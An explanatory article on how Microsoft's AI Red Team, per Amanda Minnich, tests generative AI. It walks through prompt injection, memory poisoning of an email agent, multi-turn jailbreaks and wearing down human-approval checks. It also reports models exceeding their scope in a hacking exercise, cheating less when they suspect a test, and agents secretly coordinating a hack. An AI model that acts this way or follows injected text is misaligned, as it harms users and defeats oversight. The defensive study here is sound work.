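# Amanda Minnich on how red-teaming generative AI differs from traditional security testing

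## What Minnich means by AI red teaming

AI red teaming means probing an AI model or product for security weaknesses and harmful behaviour, acting as both attackers and ordinary users would. The name comes from computer security, where a red team stages a mock attack so that defenders can learn from it before a real one. Most of the work today concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Amanda Minnich leads a research team within Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests Microsoft's AI products and OpenAI's models before release. In talks, courses and interviews since 2024, she has explained why this testing differs from earlier security testing.

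Minnich used machine learning for defence before she began testing it as a target. In Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101*, a video course for newcomers, she says she has combined machine learning and security in her work since 2012. She first worked on classifying malicious software, at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and at the security company Mandiant. At Twitter, according to her Black Hat speaker biography, she looked for election interference, spam campaigns and other abuse using graph clustering, which picks out groups of accounts with unusually dense links. She joined Microsoft's AI Red Team in about 2021 as an operator, a member who carries out the tests. Since late autumn 2024 she has led its research team, which studies the risks of emerging technologies.

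Early in 2024 she set out her argument in episode 90 of the Azure Security Podcast, a show about Microsoft's cloud. The other guest was Pete Bryan, who had joined the team about six weeks earlier and is now its technical lead. That August, at the Black Hat USA security conference in Las Vegas, she taught for two days and sat on an AI safety panel with speakers from Kudelski Security, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. SC Media's *AI Red Teaming and AI Safety*, an interview for Enterprise Security Weekly, covers both the teaching and the panel. In 2025 she returned to the Azure Security Podcast for episode 111, on agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools on a user's behalf. Microsoft's ten-episode series *AI Red Teaming 101*, partly presented by her former teammate Gary Lopez, dates from around the middle of that year. Her latest paper, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and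 colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can make coding agents act against their users.

Minnich's fullest written statement on AI red teaming is a joint paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and 24 colleagues, 2025). It draws on more than 80 operations, which had covered more than 100 products by October 2024. Minnich and colleagues chose the cases and drew the lessons themselves, with no comparison group, so the paper is good evidence of how Microsoft does the work but weak evidence that the work finds what it should. One lesson helps define red teaming by distinguishing it from benchmarking. A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to many models and compares the scores, whereas a red team also looks for harms that nobody has yet written a question for.

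### The contrast with covert testing

Security professionals distinguish penetration testing from red teaming. A penetration test is a time-limited search for exploitable weaknesses in a system, done with its owners' knowledge and agreement. Traditional red teaming is longer and covert. The team imitates a real, advanced attacker, such as a foreign state's hackers, and tries to reach its goal unnoticed. Besides finding weaknesses, this shows whether anyone would have spotted an intruder.

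In the Microsoft course, Minnich calls traditional red teaming "double blind" and says that AI red teaming "tends to be single blind". In a double-blind exercise, the defenders do not know about the attack, and the attackers start without inside knowledge of the target. In a single-blind exercise, the product team knows about the testing. The whole team shares this wording, since Bryan (2024) used the same two terms in *AIRT Wrapped*, a talk for the BruCON security conference.

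The term "single blind" fits the practice only loosely. On the Azure Security Podcast, Minnich described testers who share a test plan with the product's owners, report findings as they go and ask questions about the system when they need to, which is closer to collaboration than to blind testing. But many of the models they test are closed, so they cannot inspect the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. This makes it harder to trace a fault to its cause.

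Her other points of contrast follow from this openness, or are at least consistent with it. A covert engagement lasts several months, partly because moving hastily risks exposure, while her team's operations took two to three weeks when she described them in 2024. Her team also doesn't have to limit its activity to avoid detection, as a covert team does. Some of the work is manual, with an operator typing requests into the product to try to make it misbehave, and some uses ordinary web application testing techniques. For other operations the team runs PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for sending many test prompts to an AI system and scoring the replies. Minnich spoke of thousands to tens of thousands of prompts in a single operation, a volume that would immediately expose a covert attacker. Because the team works openly, the exercise cannot show whether the company's monitoring would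 catch a real intruder.

Traditional red teams imitate adversaries. Minnich's operators also imitate people who mean no harm, because they want to find what a model produces inadvertently as well as what an adversary can make it produce. Traditional red teams look for security harms, such as stolen data, leaked credentials or unauthorized actions. AI red teams also look for safety harms, which Microsoft calls responsible AI harms. These are harmful output or behaviour, such as hate speech, stereotyping or dangerous advice.

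### How language models changed the work

Some of these traits are recent even at Microsoft. Minnich and the 2025 paper both date the team to 2018, but according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar launched it in 2019. In its first years the team focused on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine learning systems, which are the classic concerns of computer security. Minnich recalled on the Azure Security Podcast that engagements then lasted three to four months and that the team had customers both inside and outside Microsoft. The models were already in use when testing began. Each was new to the testers, who had time to do research during the engagement. She said it took a few years to convince people that AI security needed its own specialists.

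Large language models, the networks that are trained on huge amounts of text and power chatbots, upset this arrangement. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media in April 2025 that the team gained access to OpenAI's GPT-4 before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, and that the team's tools, processes and catalogue of known failures suddenly did not work. The team had to reconsider who the attacker was and what an attack could achieve.

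Minnich said that by early 2024 her team's operations had shrunk to two to three weeks, testing had moved to before release, and the team was perhaps seven times as large as it had been a year and a half earlier. It no longer had to justify its existence, because its tests had become part of how Microsoft ships products. According to Microsoft, dozens of security and responsible AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours probing its Bing chatbot before release, after other specialists had already tested the underlying GPT-4 model. More recently the team has sought outside help. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presents an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

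This history weakens one part of Minnich's contrast. Her team was already an AI red team before 2022, when it could spend three or four months on an engagement, so short engagements cannot be part of the definition of AI red teaming. Engagements took only weeks later because the company was putting language models into many products at once and wanted each one checked before launch. The timing of the tests has the same explanation, so it doesn't belong in the definition either. Openness and the ordinary user are better candidates, although Minnich herself raised a difficulty with openness.

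### Which differences survive

On the podcast in 2024, Minnich described her team's method as "more like a pen test". Penetration testing shares most of the features she contrasts with traditional red teaming. Penetration testers work with the owner's knowledge, usually for weeks rather than months and often before a launch, and they have no need to hide. Every item on her list accurately describes how Microsoft's practice differs from covert red teaming, but single-blind working, the short timetable and cooperation with the product team are not differences from penetration testing. Her remark that AI red teamers use fast-changing tools while traditional teams have mature ones can also be set aside, because it reflects the field's age.

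AI red teaming still differs from traditional security testing in three ways. It covers failures that arise from ordinary use, it looks for safety harms as well as security harms, and it has to account for the randomness in a model's output, which makes a single test result hard to interpret. Behaving like a well-meaning customer would turn up little for a penetration tester, but it might give an AI red teamer a good deal to report, since a model can stereotype a group of people in reply to an innocent question.

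The attacker has changed too, though less completely. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating nation states and other advanced adversaries. His team now also considers a persona it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". Curious people with time and no special training found many of the best-known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training or instructions. Amateurs also attack conventional systems, so the difference is one of degree. They can attack a chatbot using only language, without the kind of ready-made tool they would usually need to attack a web server.

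### Disputes over the name

One objection is that the term "AI red teaming" covers so much that it tells an outsider almost nothing. Michael Feffer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of the research literature and of exercises that companies had made public. The exercises differed in their purpose, what the testers examined, who took part, what resources they had, and how the results were used. A company could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed a model without saying whether anyone had tested what a customer or regulator cared about. Feffer and colleagues warned that faith in red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". The term's meaning mattered legally at the time, because President Biden's 2023 executive order had defined AI red teaming and required developers of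 the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump later revoked the order.

Microsoft has a partial reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding under fixed headings: the system tested, the actor the testers imitated, the techniques they used, the weakness they exploited and the impact. These records make clear what the team tested and against whom, but people outside the company seldom see them, and other organizations don't have to use the format. Two years after the survey, the term still had no settled meaning. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells security tests, defines AI red teaming as a simulated, targeted attack that tests a client's detection and response. Minnich's team works in full view of the product's owners and does not test detection or response.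 The firm's "AI red teaming" is much closer to what she calls traditional red teaming.

Other writers would resolve the vagueness by tying AI red teaming more closely to established practice. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, including Feffer, treat it as a specialised descendant of cyber red teaming. They want AI teams to adopt the discipline of cyber teams, including realistic adversaries and formal rules of engagement, and cyber teams to learn about failures that no software patch can repair. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise place the practice within established software testing and evaluation. Neither group denies that AI brings new weaknesses, but both proposals suggest that Minnich's emphasis on difference carries a risk, because people who think of their field as new may neglect methods that already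 work.

Sven Cattell, who organised a large public exercise in attacking chatbots at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, put that worry more bluntly at the BSides Las Vegas conference in 2024. According to the abstract in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, the first documented vulnerability in a machine learning model dates from 2004, and several teams had managed such risks for over a decade before the newcomers arrived. Cattell also argued that much of what the newcomers do is not red teaming, because stopping a chatbot from saying bad things is brand safety, testing for bias is safety assessment, and neither involves an adversary. The abstract calls even Cattell's own DEF CON event, the Generative Red Team, misnamed.

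Minnich largely agrees with Cattell about the history. She said on the Azure Security Podcast that researchers in machine learning fairness had raised these concerns for years, and that much of the rest feels to her like content moderation, which she did at Twitter. Her own career is slight evidence for Cattell's chronology. Siva Kumar's account of GPT-4 counts against the abstract's further claim that the field is "not that different" now, since a team with years of practice found that its methods had stopped working. But the methods that failed were tools and procedures, and older habits, such as asking who would attack a system and why, may still work well enough.

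Cattell's point about the missing adversary is harder to answer, because it concerns the features that distinguish Minnich's work from a penetration test, namely ordinary users and safety harms. Without these, AI red teaming would be penetration testing of an unusually unpredictable product, but including them means that part of the work has no adversary. The best reply is that, in practice, plenty of safety testing does involve an adversary, such as someone trying to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. Bryan also noted in 2024 that techniques for finding one sort of problem help to find the other, since a jailbreak that produces offensive text in one product can help to steal data from another. If a company split the work between a security team and an ethics team, both would have to learn the same techniques. This is a good reason to keep the work together, though it hardly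 shows that "red teaming" is the right term for all of it.

By June 2026 the dispute had shifted from the term "red teaming" to how companies should organise their teams. CSO Online reported that people in the field were still asking what the job is, even as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia ran dedicated teams. Microsoft kept its AI red team separate from its traditional one, but Bryan said that agents were pushing the two together, because an agent combines the risks of conventional software with those of AI. He expected the "AI" in "AI red teaming" to become almost redundant in time, because everyone in security would be using AI anyway. That reason is about the tools testers use and doesn't settle what they test. His point about agents is a better argument for a merger, and it fits the advice Minnich gave on the Azure Security Podcast in 2025, that traditional security practices still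 apply to agents and that developers should follow them "even more intensely".

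## Why one test result proves little when outputs vary

A penetration tester who has found a way into a web server can usually demonstrate it again, but an AI red teamer often cannot repeat a successful attack because generative models produce their output partly at random. Minnich explains in Microsoft's course that a language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token should come next. It repeatedly samples a token from probabilities it learned in training and adds it to the text until the reply is complete.

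A single test can therefore miss a failure, though Minnich does not spell this out. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, a model gives a 98% probability to a first word that begins a refusal and 2% to one that begins a helpful answer. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the first word can determine whether the whole reply refuses or helps. The model would then give a helpful answer to the same prompt about once in 50 attempts. Developers can remove most of the randomness by making the system always choose the most likely token, but a red team has to test the product with the settings that customers will get.

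Outputs also vary with the wording of the prompt. According to Minnich, developers add safety behaviour late in training, on top of what the model has already learned, and small changes in wording, tone or context can make that behaviour fail. After one refusal, a tester therefore knows little about how the model will respond to the same prompt again, and even less about its response to a slightly different one. One harmful reply is more informative because it proves that the model can fail.

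### What a harmful reply leaves unknown

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a red team that has found a prompt that produces a harmful reply still doesn't know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. It also doesn't know why the prompt worked or what else would work, because researchers understand little of what happens inside a large model. The team may also be unsure whether the reply counts as harm, since deciding that takes a detailed policy. Traditional vulnerabilities, by contrast, are "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity", they write.

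They are writing about safety harms, but the likelihood and cause of many security harms are just as uncertain. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email, chance affects whether an AI assistant follows it and leaks data. The damage from security harms is easier to judge, since nobody needs a detailed policy to recognise a stolen password.

Closed models also make lasting repairs harder. Minnich said on the Azure Security Podcast in 2024 that without the weights it is more difficult to fix a whole class of problems "rather than just like whack a mole". Open weights would only partly help, because researchers also struggle to explain models they can inspect.

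Randomness makes it hard to confirm even a single repair. Suppose a prompt causes harm 5% of the time and the product team makes a change that has no effect. The prompt will still pass a single retest 95% of the time. The red team would need about 60 clean retries in a row to bring the chance of wrongly accepting such a change below 5%, and those retries would test only one wording of the prompt.

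### How many trials are enough

If a fault appears with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent (the result of one does not affect the next), the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a hypothetical failure rate of 1%, one trial has a 1% chance of finding the fault, and 300 trials have about a 95% chance. A tester who sees no failure in 300 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This estimate comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

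An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate gives little assurance for a product with millions of users. The 300-trial test would miss a fault that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations 97% of the time, yet that fault would cause about 100 failures in a million conversations.

| True failure rate | Chance of finding it in 300 trials | Chance of finding it in 30,000 trials | Expected failures in a million conversations |
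|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 95% | 100 |

A single test can miss a serious fault even when the fault is fairly common. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would miss the problem about four times in five. Even 43 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

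Attempts are not independent when an attacker adapts. Someone who reads each refusal and changes approach has a better chance on later attempts than on the first, and can reuse or publish whatever works. Nina Chikanov, a member of Minnich's team, demonstrates this in the Microsoft course. A model refuses a direct request for dangerous instructions, then supplies them after an automated series of innocent-looking questions, each building on the previous answer. Sending the direct request 300 times would have given a precise estimate of how often that request works, without showing that the series of questions could succeed.

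Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks require a lot of effort. AISI measured effort by timing how long its testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though testers could still bypass every system in some way. Hours of skilled work are a better measure of resistance to a determined attacker, while a failure rate per conversation is more useful for ordinary customers, who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

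### A bias that no single image can show

For some harms, a single output cannot count as a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias by acting as an average user. They wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. One picture of a female secretary does not show bias, because the stereotype is visible only in the proportion of women to men across many images.

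The paper prints four sample images but no tally, so suppose that 45 of the 50 images showed a female secretary. The 95% Wilson interval for the true share would be about 79% to 96%. That would establish a strong skew, but the team could not tell whether a later version had improved from 90% to 85%. A milder skew might go undetected, because 30 women in 50 images gives an interval of about 46% to 72%, which includes an even split. Fifty images per prompt is reasonable for catching strong stereotypes, especially when people have to label every image.

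### Automated prompts and automated scores

Labelling thousands of replies by hand is impractical. SC Media's notes for its August 2024 interview with Minnich include the host's questions about whether testers would automate the work by keeping giant cheat sheets of hostile prompts or by having one AI write prompts to use against another. PyRIT, the Microsoft team's toolkit, does both. Roman Lutz, an engineer on the team, said in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast recorded in August 2025, that the toolkit began as a way to spare testers from copying prompts out of spreadsheets.

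Gary Lopez, who created PyRIT, describes its parts in the Microsoft course. Prompt sets contain requests and fill-in templates, grouped by type of harm. Converters alter a prompt, for instance by translating or encoding it, because a filter tuned to plain English may miss the altered version. Targets connect the toolkit to the system being tested, scorers evaluate the replies, and memory records the prompts and replies. PyRIT can also link these parts in a loop, in which an attacking model writes a prompt, a scorer evaluates the target's reply, and the attacking model uses the result to try again.

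Ten templates, each with ten ways of filling the blanks and ten converters, produce 1,000 prompts. This helps to explain the size of the team's automated runs. Minnich said on the Azure Security Podcast that their purpose was to get "a broader picture of how safe the model is". Sending 10,000 different prompts once each can reveal where a model is weak, but it gives only one output per prompt. Sending 200 prompts 50 times each would also take 10,000 queries and would give a rough failure rate for each prompt, though it would cover far fewer prompts.

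Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said on Talk Python that her operators begin with a guess about which techniques will work on a new model, test it quickly at scale, and then have people examine where the model seems weak. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it doesn't measure the product's failure rate, because nobody chose the prompts to resemble what customers type.

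The team finds automation useful. Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj, another member, argued in the abstract of a conference talk, *AI Red Teaming and Automation* (2025), that manual testing alone cannot keep pace with the technology. The toolkit's paper, *PyRIT* (2024), calls traditional red teaming methods insufficient for probabilistic systems and reports that the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 80-odd operations that Bullwinkel and colleagues count up to the same month, unless one of the figures refers to products. Heavy use does not show that the counts from automated testing are accurate, because their accuracy depends on the scorer.

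The scorer in Chikanov's demonstration in the Microsoft course can miscount because it treats a refusal as safe and any other reply as a successful attack. When the target answers a question about money laundering with a warning and a general account of the stages, the scorer records a success, although banks teach their staff much the same material. Chikanov says testers may need to adjust the scorer to fit their own idea of harm. The rule would also count a confused reply to an encoded prompt as harmful, and it could miss real harm if a reply opened with an apology and then gave the instructions. One of her prompts drew a reply in Japanese, which she does not read, so during the demonstration she could rely only on the scorer's explanation.

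Small scoring errors matter most when failures are rare. Lutz said on Talk Python that the last thing a tester wants is a score that is 80% accurate. If 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a scorer is right 80% of the time about both harmful and harmless replies, it will flag 80 of the harmful replies and 1,980 of the harmless ones. The failure rate will appear to be about 21% instead of 1%, and 96% of the flagged replies will be false alarms. PyRIT's developers reduce such errors by combining scorers, so that a reply counts as a failure only if one judge finds that it is not a refusal and another finds, for example, violent content. A person can take over the scoring when the harm is new or ambiguous, or belongs to a specialist field such as medicine, where automated judges are less reliable.

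### Intermittent faults in ordinary software

Traditional vulnerabilities are usually, but not always, reproducible. A race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, can stay hidden through thousands of runs. Some attacks on a program's memory depend on where the operating system placed the data, so an attacker may crash the program several times before one attempt works. Security testers have also long relied on repetition. In fuzzing, they send a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and wait for it to crash.

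The difference is therefore partly one of degree, since most conventional faults recur on demand, while sampling can affect every reply from a chatbot. The two differ more sharply in how a fault can be explained. An engineer can usually trace a race condition to particular lines of code and prevent the order of operations that causes it, but a harmful reply has no such lines to correct, so a developer can only make it less likely to recur or add a filter to block it. Fuzzing results are also easier to score, because it is clear whether a program has crashed.

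### From the test to real use

Some failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of trials, and one alternative is to search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents like those in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

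All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet after they were told they had no access. Most of the other transcripts offered no comparable opportunity, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. Searches also miss incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked the set that contained the fourth.

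A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, which is a larger difficulty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the suspicion changed its behaviour. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but offered little estimate of how far, or in which direction, behaviour had shifted.

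A small experiment suggests that a model may behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task with an unusually blunt hint. If the effect is general, more trials would only measure more precisely how the model behaves under test. Ordinary programs seldom pose this problem, although Volkswagen engineers did program diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

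However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not excuse a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI hacking exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The 96% figure therefore weakens a clean test result much more than it weakens a bad one.

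## Testing the whole system and not only the model

The damage a bad output does depends on the product around the model. The model is the trained network, while the system is the whole product, including its filters, data, tools and permissions. Minnich's advice in Microsoft's course is to "test the whole system like an attacker would". Traditional penetration testers already do this, but AI products add a difficulty because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

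### Instructions and data in one sequence

Minnich illustrates this weakness with an assistant that summarises email. Its model receives a system prompt in which the developer tells it to summarise emails, the user's question about what has arrived, and the emails themselves, which the software retrieves. The application joins all of this text into a single sequence of tokens, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the developer's text as instructions and the emails only as content to summarise.

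Prompt injection exploits this by inserting malicious instructions into the model's input. In the direct form, the user types them. In Minnich's example, a user tells the summariser to send the emails to an outside account. Users who give away their own mail mostly harm themselves, so direct injection matters more when a product holds information its users should not see. Minnich advises developers never to put confidential data in a system prompt, because her team can usually extract it.

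In the indirect form, the instructions arrive in a document, email or web page that the model reads. In an example Gary Lopez gives in the same course, Alice sends Bob an email with extra instructions in it, and Bob asks his assistant for a summary. The assistant searches his mailbox for password-reset messages, sends the links in them to an outside website and writes an ordinary summary that mentions none of this. Bob has done nothing unusual, and wording his request more carefully would not have helped.

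Web developers faced a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into online forms. They largely solved it by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data. Lopez presents a partial substitute called spotlighting, which Microsoft published in 2024. The application marks untrusted text by putting symbols around it, inserting a symbol between its words or encoding all of it, and tells the model not to obey anything in it. Lopez points out that attackers can imitate the surrounding symbols, and that marks between words fail in languages that don't use spaces. Developers can also train a model to give the system prompt priority over other text. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect better defences to combine changes to the model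 with changes to the system, but say such measures can only reduce the risk.

### Limits outside the model

The effect of Alice's email depends on what the assistant can do. If it could only summarise that email, the worst result would be a misleading summary or a malicious link. The theft also requires access to the rest of the mailbox and a way to send data out. Each added ability makes a hidden instruction more damaging and needs a limit that applies whatever the model writes.

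| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction can cause | A limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one email | A false summary or a malicious link | Strip links from summaries |
| Search the mailbox | A summary that draws on unrelated private mail | Open the mailbox only for requests that need it |
| Send mail or open web addresses | Private mail reaches the attacker | Allow only approved recipients and sites |
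| Store memories | The attack continues in later sessions | Require the user's approval for new memories |

Minnich advises developers to enforce the important limits in software that the model cannot override, because the right wording can make a model ignore its instructions, and products give models private data and the power to act. Bullwinkel and colleagues state the first reason strongly, writing that developers must assume a model with untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output" and will reveal any private information in that input.

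On the Azure Security Podcast in 2024, Minnich gave the example of a model with access to a database. The developer tells the model not to delete any data, but the back end would carry out a deletion command if it received one. Anyone who jailbreaks the model can then delete the data. One of the hosts suggested connecting the model through an account that can read the database but not change it, so that a deletion command would fail even if an attacker got the model to send one.

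The two designs also need different tests. A red team has to try many prompts to test the instruction, and even hundreds of refusals leave some doubt because outputs vary. It can test the read-only account by inspecting the permissions and trying one deletion. When a limit is enforced outside the model, testers get the reproducible results they are used to in conventional software.

Restricting permissions does not remove every risk. A read-only account protects data from deletion but not from disclosure, so the application must also limit each query to records the user may see. An assistant whose job includes sending email still needs permission to send it. The usual safeguard for such actions is human approval, which Minnich recommended in 2025 wherever the impact is high.

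Requiring a person to approve an agent's action is a weaker safeguard than denying the agent permission to take it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of testing deployed agents, lists bypassing human approval as the failure that testers exploited most consistently. They wore users down with repeated requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft now advises developers to build the approval message from the action itself, because the agent's description may be misleading, and to use fixed rules to decide when approval is required. Microsoft publishes no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how often approval stopped an attack.

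### The car that sold for a dollar

Minnich has used the same real case in her course and her podcast appearance on agents. In late 2023 a user told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and to call each reply a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell a new SUV for one dollar.

Her two accounts conflict. On the Azure Security Podcast in 2025, she said that the chatbot could "initiate transactions" and that the trick got someone a $70,000 car for a dollar. The host asked whether the real problem was the process behind the chatbot, and she agreed. In the course, she places the dealership in Quebec and says that the chatbot wasn't connected to a payment system, so the dealer lost no money.

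Press reports fit the course's account better, except for the location. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) identifies the dealer as Chevrolet of Watsonville, in California. Minnich's version of the chatbot's reply closely matches the one in Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, which is about Watsonville, so "Quebec" is probably a mistake. Both outlets report that the offer was not legally binding. CATA's *Chevrolet Dealer's Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* (2023), a trade association notice, says the chatbot was there to give customers information. The Decoder reported that it did offer to close a deal with another user in the chat, but a chatbot can make that offer without being able to carry it out. None of these reports describes a completed sale.

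The case is therefore poor evidence that letting a chatbot handle transactions is dangerous, but it does show that a customer's message can override a developer's instructions. It also supports the argument for limits outside the model, because this chatbot could not sell a car and caused embarrassment, while one that controlled sales might have caused a financial loss. Even a chatbot that only answers questions can lose a company money. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares.

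Aharon Horwitz, the head of Fullpath, which supplied the dealer's chatbot, told Business Insider that people had spent hours trying to make it misbehave and that most attempts failed. He had an interest in saying so, but the reporter looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Still, one reply went viral, and Fullpath shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site.

### A flaw with no AI in it

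Some faults in AI products lie outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an application that used generative AI to process video and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. A specially made video file could make the service send requests inside the company's network and reveal resources that outsiders should not reach. The testers began by scanning the services the application used, as a penetration tester would. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

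A team that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite another weakness that such a team would have missed, which outside researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could reconstruct the replies from the lengths of the tokens in encrypted traffic. Safety training could not have fixed either problem. These cases support testing the whole system, but they don't show that AI red teaming differs from older security testing.

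Another Microsoft operation combined old and new weaknesses. The testers used prompts in a language scarce in training data to learn about the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, ran the script, and extracted private user data. Testing the model alone could have shown that it would write such a script, but not that the script would expose private user data.

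### An assistant with a corrupted memory

On the podcast in 2025, Minnich described an email agent her team had built with a searchable store of memories. An incoming email contained an instruction to remember to forward certain messages to an outside address. The agent saved this instruction and followed it when later messages arrived, so a single email caused it to keep leaking messages.

In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 Microsoft white paper co-written by Minnich, Bryan, Severi and colleagues tested an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sent it one poisoned email and then 30 ordinary ones, ten of which concerned internal code and called for a reply. The assistant forwarded the correspondence to the attacker in four of those ten cases. In the other six, it had not checked its memory before replying. The team then added instructions to the system prompt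 to search memory before responding to any email, and the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

Ten emails give only a rough estimate, and the 95% Wilson interval for the first rate runs from about 17% to 69%. The reason for the failures is more informative than the rate. An instruction in the new prompt that should have made the assistant more useful also made the attack work better. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off in Microsoft's Phi-3 models, where the larger versions followed users' instructions better, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

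This experiment is the best evidence here for Minnich's view, because the attack's success rate roughly doubled between the first test and the second even though the model's weights did not change. Without the stored memory, the attack could not have lasted beyond the first email.

A user might not notice such an attack for some time. The assistant handled unrelated mail normally. Its replies often mentioned the forwarding at first, but a reworded attack made the leak much harder to spot. Bryan and colleagues recommend outside validation before an assistant saves a memory, and a check on each memory before it influences an action. A conventional rule against sending internal code to outside addresses would probably have stopped this leak too.

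The team ran the experiment on a purpose-built assistant, not a product. But outside researchers, including Johann Rehberger, have reported memory-related cases to Microsoft's security response centre. *Guarding AI memory* (Microsoft, 2026) draws on those cases and recommends that designers establish where a memory came from and the intent behind it before the system stores it.

### Agents that act on what they read

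In 2024 Minnich told a host that she worried about models that take in data and can also act for users. By 2025 agents had become her team's main example of such models. She pointed out that agents can do harm without any attacker, such as by inventing a destination and booking a flight to the wrong part of the world. Connecting several agents adds to the risk, because an attacker who compromises one can use it to manipulate the others.

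Minnich wants developers to apply traditional security practices to agents, including controlling who can instruct them and what they can access, running them in an isolated environment, and logging what they do. She also suggests using other AI models to watch for unusual behaviour. These monitors may catch a lot, but they are language models too, and a hidden instruction that misleads the agent might also mislead the monitor, so they are better used alongside permissions than in place of them.

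Microsoft's 2026 findings support her concern. Injection through outside content was still its testers' most reliable way into a system. Once someone had started the agent, some attacks went from an incoming message to data theft without further human action. Microsoft writes that such attacks "will not be surfaced by model-level evaluation alone". Minnich had outside attackers in mind, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unapproved message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

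### What travels with the model

Limits outside the model work best on actions, because a developer can take away the permission to delete a table or send an email. They work less well when the text itself is dangerous. If a model can explain how to make a weapon, there is no permission to take away, and the developer can only try to filter the explanation. That knowledge goes with the model into every product built on it, and each product team may filter it differently. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can run it without a filter.

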